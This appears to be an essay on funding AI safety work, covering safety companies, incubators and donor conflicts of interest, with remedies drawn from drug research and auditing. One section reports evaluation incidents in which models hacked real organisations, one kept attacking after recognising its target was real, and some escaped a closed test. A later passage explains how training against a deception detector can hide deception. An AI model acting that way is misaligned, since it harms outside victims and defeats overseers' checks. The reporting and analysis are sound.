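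Customers also test whether a company's tool works, because the company loses income as soon as they decide it doesn't, whereas a research group has to persuade a grantmaker only every year or two. This testing takes no time from the field's few grantmakers. A profitable company can also pay for research that no customer would buy, and its founders may later become donors.

A safety company's tools, like other safety work, may also speed up AI development. Supporters answer that so many people already work on capabilities that a small company's contribution hardly matters. This argument is reasonable for a company with 20 engineers, but much less so for a laboratory with billions of dollars. AE Studio, a software consultancy that wants to see many more safety companies, surveyed over 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, and about 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research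 that might also advance capabilities.

### Three kinds of safety company

AE Studio builds software for clients and spends some of the profit on alignment research, especially on ideas that few other groups are pursuing. Nobody outside the company has to approve these projects, so it can back ideas that grantmakers would reject. As a private company, it doesn't have to publish what it spends, but a hypothetical consultancy gives a sense of scale. With $30 million in annual revenue and a 15% profit margin, it would make $4.5 million a year, and half of that could pay about ten people to do research.

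AE Studio's clients pay for software, so their satisfaction doesn't show whether its alignment research is good. As AI systems get better at writing code, clients may need fewer consultants, and the income that funds the research could shrink just when the research becomes urgent.

Other companies sell safety tools or tests directly. Goodfire, in San Francisco, makes tools for looking inside AI models and changing how they behave. In February 2026 it announced a $150 million funding round that valued it at $1.25 billion (*Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*). Irregular, in Tel Aviv, tests how well new models can hack. It raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported value of $450 million, according to ComplexDiscovery. A year later, Globes reported that Irregular was raising more at a value of $1.5 billion, although the round wasn't final (*Irregular raising funds at $1.5b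 valuation*, 2026). Irregular had 50 employees at the time, so that value would be $30 million per employee.

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) has raised far more than either of them. Ilya Sutskever, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, started it with two partners in June 2024 to build AI that is both safe and much more intelligent than people. Investors valued it at $5 billion in September 2024, according to Fortune (2025), and at $32 billion in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product*. The chip maker Nvidia bought a large stake in July 2026. Singh puts Nvidia's investment at $5 billion and SSI's total funding at $8 billion.

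The $8 billion should not be counted as spending on safety. According to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026), SSI told investors that Nvidia's money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. Much of the money will probably go back to Nvidia for chips. SSI has promised to keep safety ahead of capabilities, but outsiders can't tell how it divides its budget. SSI shows that a promise of safety can attract a lot of capital, but when Nvidia invested, it had no product and lacked the customers and profits that are supposed to make companies a good way to do this work.

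### Specialist investors and incubators

A new safety company usually needs money and advice long before a large investor will consider it. *Founder Toolkit*, a directory updated in March 2026, lists more than a dozen investors and incubators that specialise in this stage. Halcyon Futures, a nonprofit and investment fund, looks for leaders in business, policy and universities and helps them start AI safety projects. The Safe AI Fund invests in very young companies and mentors their founders. Entrepreneur First, which helps people find a co-founder and start a company, runs a programme for defensive technology based on ideas like Buterin's. Two other programmes, Seldon Lab and 5050, last about three months.

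These investors normally ask for shares in return. Suppose a fund puts $100,000 into each of 30 start-ups when each is worth $10 million, so it owns 1% of each one. Later investors dilute each stake to 0.6%. If 29 of the start-ups fail, the remaining one must be worth $500 million for the fund to get its $3 million back.

The fund can accept 29 failures, but each founder has only one company. The fund also has a strong reason to prefer ideas with huge markets. A test for one rare but catastrophic danger might have only five possible customers, so this fund would have to turn it down however useful it was. Halcyon can avoid this problem because it makes grants as well as investments.

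There is little published evidence of results. The directory credits Halcyon with helping to launch Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, but names no companies for the Safe AI Fund or Entrepreneur First's programme. Goodfire's valuation is good for its investors but doesn't show that any model is safer. Defensive programmes also accept a wide range of ideas, which can include medical software or autonomous weapons that have little to do with AI's gravest risks. Incubators could help donors by reporting how many of their companies still do safety work after three years.

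Ordinary investors take over the funding once a company is established. Greenoaks Capital, which planned to put $500 million into SSI in 2025, was one of the two firms leading Irregular's new round. Donors therefore don't need to help companies like these raise money. They would add more by backing founders whose ideas are too early or too unprofitable for firms like Greenoaks.

### Which safety work has customers

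Businesses will pay to prevent mistakes that cost them money now. CiOL's *Disseqt AI Raises $8 Million to Secure Enterprise AI Agents* describes a Dublin company whose software tests AI agents before banks and insurers use them, then blocks answers that break the customer's rules. Plurai raised $13 million for a similar service that tests agents on thousands of simulated requests. Jewish News' *The Israeli founders giving AI agents a test drive* reports Plurai's claim that early partners cut the failures reaching users by 82% and running costs by 97%. Nobody independent has confirmed either figure, but many customers would buy the product for the lower costs alone.

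| Work | Who might pay | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing business agents for errors and leaks | Banks, insurers, retailers | Mistakes already cost them money |
| Testing new models for hacking ability | AI companies, governments | They want to know the risks before release |
| Tools for looking inside models | AI companies, laboratories | The tools can also improve models |
| Research on whether future models might deceive their developers | Hardly anyone | The benefit is uncertain and goes to everybody |
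| Advising governments on rules for AI companies | Donors and governments | The companies might have to pay more |

Customers ignore most of the harm that would fall on other people. Suppose a test costs an AI company $2 million and prevents an expected $1 million of damage to the company and $50 million to everyone else. The test is well worth doing, but the company would lose $1 million by buying it. A law or an insurance policy that required the test would create a market for it. Until then, the test will be done only if a donor pays for it.

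Companies also have reasons to keep useful results secret. A founder who wants to sell her start-up to an AI company has less to sell if she has published everything her researchers discovered. A grant that requires publication is therefore often better than an investment for alignment research that every developer should use.

### Irregular and the companies it tests

AI companies buy outside tests because few people would trust them to judge their own models. Very few suppliers can do the most advanced testing. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, relaying CNBC, quotes an industry executive who named Irregular, the nonprofit METR and Apollo Research. A mistake at one supplier can therefore affect several AI companies.

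This happened in 2026 to Irregular, which runs simulated company networks where models try to hack fictional targets. Some of the simulations were connected to the internet by mistake, and one fictional company had the same name as a real website. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations. In a separate case, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test and attacked Hugging Face.

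Some of the damage was serious. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a model that accessed several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. The models mostly treated these targets as part of the exercise because Anthropic had told them they had no internet access. However, one model kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real.

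Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the shared name to "human oversight". The company typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, later blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Customers who want to release a model quickly probably add to that pressure.

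Anthropic could also have caught the problem. Its earliest incidents date from April, but it didn't start searching its records until 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It then found six bad runs among 141,006. Anthropic accepted that both companies should have checked the internet connections and watched the tests more closely. The two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

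The way the news came out is stronger evidence of a conflict of interest than the original mistake. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that Irregular told the affected developers in late July, but the public learned of the incidents in stages over seven weeks. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 7 August Irregular declined to say whether any customers besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had the same problem. Irregular already knew that Google did. It later published its own report, claiming that "all relevant customers" had already commented publicly, although Google still hadn't.

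Google confirmed its models' three break-ins in September, after The Wall Street Journal discovered them. It hadn't thought a public statement necessary because the models did no damage and it had made sure the three companies knew, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*. Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, which is normal in security work. But if a tester needs its customer's permission to reveal a failure, the public can't rely on the tester to report one.

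Irregular says all the disclosures concern one issue from a single test scenario. Constantin accepts there was one underlying problem and sees it mainly as a failure to manage a supplier. That is partly reassuring, because it means four companies didn't independently lose control of their models. But Anthropic described three different scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident" (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*). He is right, and anyone deciding whether to trust Irregular's tests needs to know how many incidents there were.

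Irregular has promised to check fictional names before every run, have people review more of the models' actions and set up a team to challenge its assumptions. Woodward pointed out that it gave no dates and no way for outsiders to check its progress. The UK AI Security Institute, which had an incident in its tests that summer, reported the number of incidents, named the models and promised an independent review. The institute doesn't depend on AI companies for its income. That independence probably made it easier for the institute to be open, though it didn't prevent the incident.

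Irregular hasn't suffered commercially for the mistake. Its co-founder Omer Nevo told Globes that its work with the leading AI companies had grown, and its valuation more than tripled. Customers may have decided that the mistake was easy to fix, or that they had few alternatives. Either way, competition alone is unlikely to make testers report their failures.

An AI company's contract with its tester could require the tester to warn any outside victim within two days and publish the number of incidents within 30 days, whether or not the company approves. Under that rule, the public would have heard about Google's incidents by late August. The contract could also require insurance for damage to outsiders, who never agreed to take part in a test.

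### Mission drift

A safety company can also fail by gradually moving to more profitable work. OpenAI is the best-known example. Goodfire, a newer company, has attracted some criticism. Longterm Wiki's unofficial profile, *Goodfire*, describes a debate among safety researchers about the company's move towards using interpretability to train models as well as inspect them.

Suppose a tool detects signs of deception inside a model, and a developer trains the model until the signs disappear. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned to deceive in a way the tool can't detect, and the developer can no longer use the tool to tell which. Using such tools for training is also likely to be more profitable than using them for checks, because a company will pay more for a better model than for a warning that its model is unsafe.

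Goodfire hasn't necessarily abandoned its original purpose. In 2025, it already said in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* that it wanted to change how people design models. Anthropic invested in that round, so it owns part of a company whose tools might one day provide evidence against Anthropic's models. This is a reason to have someone else check any important finding.

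SSI could face a similar problem. It has promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", but Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that a first product might be close. Selling a model early would let outsiders test it, but it would also bring customers, competitors and the commercial pressure SSI was meant to avoid.

Many supporters of safety companies want them to start as public benefit corporations, as Goodfire did. This protects directors who put safety ahead of profit, but doesn't force them to do so. Before taking investors' money, founders can add firmer promises, such as keeping the right to publish safety findings and limiting the share of income from any one AI company. With a 25% limit, losing an angry customer would hurt the company but not close it.

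Another proposal is for safety start-ups to share some of their gains. If 50 start-ups each put 1% of their shares into a common fund and one became worth $10 billion, the fund would hold up to $100 million even if all the others failed. Divided equally, that would be $2 million for each founding team. A founder with a stake in the others' success would have less reason to abandon a useful but unprofitable idea. The start-ups would have to agree before anyone knew which would succeed, because the winner would have little reason to join afterwards.

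## Keeping funded work independent of the donors' companies

Much of the new money for AI safety will come from people who own shares in the companies that the field studies, and part of the field's job is to find fault with those companies. Donors can influence this work without asking for anything, because a nonprofit's staff know who pays their salaries and that they could lose that funding.

### How the money can bend the work

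Donors can influence a field most directly by refusing to fund its critics. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, says Open Philanthropy did this in 2023, when it declined to explore campaigning for a pause in AI development. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she writes that Open Philanthropy staff gave her "nonsensical reasons" and lied to her because "they serve Anthropic's interests."

Elmore offers no direct evidence of that motive, but the conflict of interest was real. In 2023 Moskovitz and Tuna, who supplied nearly all of Open Philanthropy's money, still held their Anthropic shares personally, and Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president. Transformer reported the accusation in March 2026 alongside a statement from Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, but the statement covered other matters. One reader of Elmore's post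 suggested that a funder could honestly decide against supporting a campaign for a pause, because people disagree about whether it would work, how the public would react and how much safety work is possible inside the companies.

Elmore's group has received other AI money. She says its funders include the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn, who owns about 1% of Anthropic, makes many of his grants. Transformer published her charge even though Coefficient is its main funder. Coefficient could help settle the question by explaining how it has treated equally unproven campaigns that don't threaten Anthropic.

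Self-censorship is harder to detect because it leaves no rejected applications. Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell told The New Indian Express that "nonprofits tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is." A researcher might have two ideas, one for making chatbots resist hidden instructions and another for checking whether Anthropic understates the dangers of its models. If she expects Anthropic staff to fund her next project, she may never propose the second.

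The hope of a job could affect her more than a grant would. Another reader of Elmore's post argued that people who want a highly paid safety job at Anthropic have good reason not to criticise it. That is plausible because the companies pay much more than nonprofits, but nobody has measured how often people hold back criticism for this reason.

Friendships and shared beliefs also make independence difficult. Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, led the February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models. The new version provides for outside reviews of the company's risk reports. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) says the reviewers should have no Anthropic shares and no other ties that could look like a conflict of interest. Karnofsky warns that this will be hard, because many employees are socially part of the AI safety community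 and could become "a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best suited to review the company.

This was one of his reasons for not committing Anthropic to such reviews until its models reach a very high level of capability, though the company had already started arranging a review of its current report. Karnofsky deserves credit for raising the problem himself, but his answer left Anthropic to judge which reviewers were too close to it. In April 2026 the company gave its independent trust the power to request a review and approve the choice of reviewer, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026).

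The trust has drawn on the same community. The first five trustees listed in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* included Paul Christiano, whose research centre spun off METR, and the interim head of Effective Ventures' American arm. METR's staff have similar ties. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a METR employee wrote that only two or three of its current staff had worked full-time on technical safety before joining, so METR hadn't taken many people from other groups. Another commenter disagreed, having recognised about half of the staff's names from four to eight years around AI safety. Both statements can be true, because people can be friends for years without working in the same field. Friends may also agree about which dangers matter most, in which case an honest reviewer could overlook the same problem as the company.

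Donors who hold shares also lose money if regulation makes AI companies less valuable. At $95 a share, a law that cut Anthropic's share price by 10% would reduce the value of the employees' pledges and the company's match by $7.5 billion. If a twentieth of that money was going to AI safety, the field would lose $375 million, about two thirds of what donors gave it in 2025.

An early employee with $150 million to direct would have $15 million less to give. She might oppose the law for unselfish reasons, because $15 million buys a lot of research or malaria nets. Promising to give all the money away therefore doesn't remove the conflict.

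Karnofsky describes similar pressure inside Anthropic. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed certain danger thresholds could have forced the company to pause. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models hadn't crossed them, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. He concluded that Anthropic should weaken the consequences of crossing a threshold so that its staff could assess the risks honestly. Critics replied that those consequences were the main reason to trust the policy. Having the risks assessed by someone who loses nothing from a bad result would allow both honesty and strict consequences, but only if that person is independent.

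### What the groups' rules allow

METR has the strictest published rules among the groups that test AI models. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take gifts "made by or at the direction of" people who work at the leading ones. The table compares METR's rules with Epoch AI's *Funders* and with the consulting policy in the research nonprofit FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency*. It also includes the rules of two groups outside technical research, the Tarbell Center and the AI Now Institute. Tarbell trains AI journalists and publishes Transformer. AI Now, which studies the power of technology companies, stopped taking corporate money in mid-2022, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Now Institute*.

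| Group | Money from AI companies | Gifts from their staff |
|---|---|---|
| METR | None, but it uses free model access and computing | None from staff of leading AI companies |
| Epoch AI | Paid projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic | No ban stated with its list of funders |
| FAR.AI | Charges companies for consulting | No published rule as of March 2026 |
| Tarbell Center | None from companies that develop or deploy leading models | None "currently" |
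| AI Now Institute | None, as part of a ban on all corporate donors | The quoted rule covers only corporate donors |

METR's stated rule has become stricter, even though a looser one could now bring in more money. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that METR would take gifts from company employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of its funding. Barnes listed this among METR's "conflicting incentives" in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI company executives and from people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it was usually stricter. In the week after Anthropic's listing, METR's *Why donate?* ruled out gifts from anyone employed by a leading AI company. Tarbell's use of the word "currently" makes it easier for Tarbell to change its mind.

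Even METR's ban covers employees more thoroughly than investors. METR thanks people from Jane Street, the trading firm that bought some of FTX's Anthropic shares, and receives grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jaan Tallinn, that fund's main funder, has much more Anthropic stock than a typical Anthropic engineer. METR also accepts money from Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds, which Anthropic employees can presumably give to. An employee who does so doesn't choose METR, so the gift may comply with the ban, but METR would still benefit from the employee's shares.

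METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, but free access creates another dependence, because a company that dislikes METR's findings could withdraw that access. Epoch AI and FAR.AI charge companies, partly because free work would subsidise very rich businesses. Both approaches are reasonable, but payment matters less if the group keeps control of what it publishes. Epoch says it considers whether it will have that control before taking on a project.

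Epoch depends far more on Coefficient than on gifts from any AI company. Coefficient has given it nearly $48 million since 2022, about 96% of the donations with published amounts. The published list leaves out most gifts below $70,000 and income from paid projects. If Anthropic employees become large donors to Coefficient's funds, their money could pay for much of Epoch's work even if none of them gives to Epoch directly. Epoch also invests part of its reserves in AI and chip stocks, so it would lose a little money if its research led to rules that hurt those companies.

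Refusing AI money makes it harder for a group to hire. Barnes wrote that METR's hiring depended partly on its fundraising, because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. If only the strictest groups turn down the new donors, they will become a smaller part of the field. Donors whose wealth doesn't come from AI could prevent this by giving to those groups first and leaving less sensitive work, such as research on vaccines, to Anthropic's employees.

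### Evidence from drug research

Nobody has measured how much AI money changes AI safety research, but medical researchers have studied the effects of company funding in their own field for decades. Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers on the subject in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. Each paper compared company-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding.

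Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of other studies found that the product worked and half reached a favourable conclusion, the figures for company-funded studies would be about 64% and 67%. The reviewers had only four papers on side effects and couldn't tell whether funding made a difference there.

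The company-funded studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks of quality, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The bias must therefore come from somewhere else. A company might compare its new drug with too low a dose of an old one, for example, or leave a disappointing study unpublished. Someone who checked only whether each study followed good methods would miss both.

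Part of the difference may be innocent, because companies probably pay for large trials only when they expect a drug to work. But that wouldn't explain why conclusions agreed with results only 0.83 times as often in company-funded studies as in other studies.

The comparison fits paid testing best. A company that hires a tester for its own model is in much the same position as a drug maker, especially if it sets the deadline and decides what the tester may publish. Gifts from employees are different, because no single engineer owns the model or designs the study, and thousands of donors won't all want the same result. The effect of one gift is probably much smaller than 27%. But drug researchers have agreed methods and public trial registers, which make missing results easier to notice. AI safety has fewer such checks, so the same amount of bias would be harder to find.

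AI safety donors may also prefer alarming results, unlike drug companies funding studies of their own products. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reported that Coefficient and similar nonprofits support Tarbell, whose fellows have worked at Time, Bloomberg and The Verge. Tarbell answered that a firewall separates its donors from its journalism. A group that exists to warn about a danger has trouble raising money after finding that the danger is small, so AI safety work needs protection from donors who fear AI as well as from those who profit from it.

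American law also requires drug makers to pay for independent scrutiny. Since 1992 they have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), now more than $4 million for a full application with clinical data. The fees cover well over half the cost of the agency's drug programme. A company can't pick its reviewers or avoid the fee by going elsewhere, which makes this system much safer than private testing.

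Drug companies gained influence over the speed of reviews instead. The FDA negotiates its review deadlines with the industry every five years. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than those approved at other times, though FDA staff disputed the data. AI testers already work to much tighter deadlines. A law that made AI companies pay for tests but let them set the timetable would repeat the mistake.

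### Remedies, and what each leaves unsolved

Donors can pay into a pooled fund and let outsiders choose the grants. If the fund doesn't tell donors about applications until it has made its decisions, a donor can't block a grant to a critic of her employer. The grantmakers should own no shares in AI companies and serve fixed terms. Donors can still stop giving, however. Losing one of 200 equal donors would cost the fund only half a percent of its income, but a grant that angered most of Anthropic's staff could cost it nearly all of it. A fund can protect itself by asking for several years of money in advance. To correct beliefs that donors and grantmakers share, it would also have to choose grantmakers from outside the donors' usual circle.

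An endowment removes the threat that a donor will stop giving, because the donor gives once and can't take the money back. A group that spends $5 million a year and can safely use 4% of its endowment each year would need $125 million. Endowing the whole field at its 2025 level of spending would take about $14 billion, or a little under a fifth of the employees' pledges and the company's match. This is affordable, but it would tie up money that the field might need in the next few years, and a bad research group could survive for decades. The endowment would also have to sell its AI shares to be fully independent of their price.

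Disclosing funders is a much smaller burden. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics test for AI models, and Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* admits that Epoch told contributors about the funding only if they asked. Epoch now promises to inform every contributor and to name the funders when it releases a test. Safety groups that campaign in elections have a similar problem. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises Public First Action for using a legal form that hides donors, even though it supports candidates who want AI companies to be more open.

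Readers who know the funder can look for missing questions and overconfident conclusions, but the bias remains. Donors can also give anonymously through donor-advised funds, so a group that doesn't want money from AI company employees should refuse anonymous gifts.

Rules about money also miss personal ties. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* bars reporters from directly covering a company if they have a significant conflict of interest, such as a spouse who works there. Testing groups and grantmakers could apply the same rule to close friends and recent colleagues. The field is so small that they would sometimes have nobody left to do the work and would need to hire from another profession.

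Donors can sell their shares before they make grants, so that the money in the charitable account no longer depends on Anthropic's success. But if a donor has $5 million of shares and gives away $1 million, her remaining $4 million still depends on the company. She would have to sell almost everything to remove the conflict of interest, and few employees can or will do that while they work there. A simpler rule would be for her to stay out of any grant decision about regulating or testing her employer.

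Governments can pay for the most sensitive work. METR, for example, gets money from the UK AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office. Officials' savings don't depend on the price of AI shares. But their governments may want AI companies to invest in the country, and a new minister can cut the budget. Karnofsky also doubts that public agencies will want to comment openly on a single company's safety practices. Public money would work better if it went to a research body with a fixed budget and a legal right to publish.

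The remaining remedy is to require audits. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company could ignore an unwelcome audit or drop its auditor.

A law could do more, but only if it also dealt with who chooses the auditor. American law requires listed companies to have outside auditors for their accounts, but Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, while earning large fees from it for other services. Congress then barred auditors from selling many such services to the companies they audit.

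An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a more thorough reform. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limits, and those factories reduced their pollution.

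AI companies could pay into a similar fund, and a public body could assign the testers. This is the most promising of these remedies because companies would pay for the tests without choosing who runs them, and there is experimental evidence that this separation works. It would be harder to apply to AI than to factory smoke, since very few groups can run the most advanced tests and there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is safe. A second team could at least repeat a random sample of the tests.

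### Whether the gifts buy approval for the race

Some critics would object even if every grant were independent. They think giving makes AI companies look responsible, which helps them recruit staff and avoid regulation while they continue to build more dangerous systems. Elmore believes technical safety work will matter little until governments have paused AI development, and that people who take safety jobs at the companies contribute to the problem. A reader of her post described these employees as props for "safety-washing".

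*Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) describes a $150 million Anthropic programme that will place 1,000 people trained to use Claude in nonprofits for a year. At least 400 of the hosts will also receive $10,000 and free credits. The help may be very useful, but it gives hundreds of respected local organisations a reason to think well of Anthropic. Safety grants could have the same effect on the people best able to explain why the company should slow down.

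Bella DeVaan, who studies how the very rich give at the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, told Gamboa that "the fox can't guard the henhouse." She thinks the public should decide what AI companies owe society. Daniela Amodei defended Anthropic by saying that it runs its research and business teams separately and wants to be open when the researchers find that AI is "doing bad things". This may produce honest research, but it doesn't give the public a say in that decision.

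Karnofsky gives the fullest argument for staying in the race. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, and that in today's politics pausing would make Anthropic "look deluded and over-alarmist". He doesn't rule out a pause in other circumstances. For now, he wants companies to choose the measures that reduce risk the most relative to the harm they do to the business. One commenter replied that Karnofsky, through his marriage, and Anthropic's chief executive both stand to become extremely rich. That is a good reason to examine his argument closely, but it doesn't show that he is wrong about Anthropic's competitors.

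The case for accepting the gifts doesn't depend on whether he is right. Anthropic's employees already own their shares. If a safety group refuses $1 million from one of them, the company will train the same models and the employee will still have the money, but the group will have several fewer researchers. Refusing helps only if the gift would make the group less willing to criticise Anthropic, or if the group's good name would help the company more than its work would help the public. Either is a real possibility for a group that advises governments or judges Anthropic's models, but unlikely for one that develops better air filters.

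The objection is therefore strongest when the gifts replace political action. Another commenter told Karnofsky that a company's leaders help to shape public support for slowing down, so the company doesn't have to take that support as given. The Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar doubts that AI companies can resist the pressure to compete unless rules hold the whole industry to account. Karnofsky agrees that society can't leave the problem to the companies. Employees who share that view can give to groups that campaign for binding rules, including rules that would reduce the value of their own shares.
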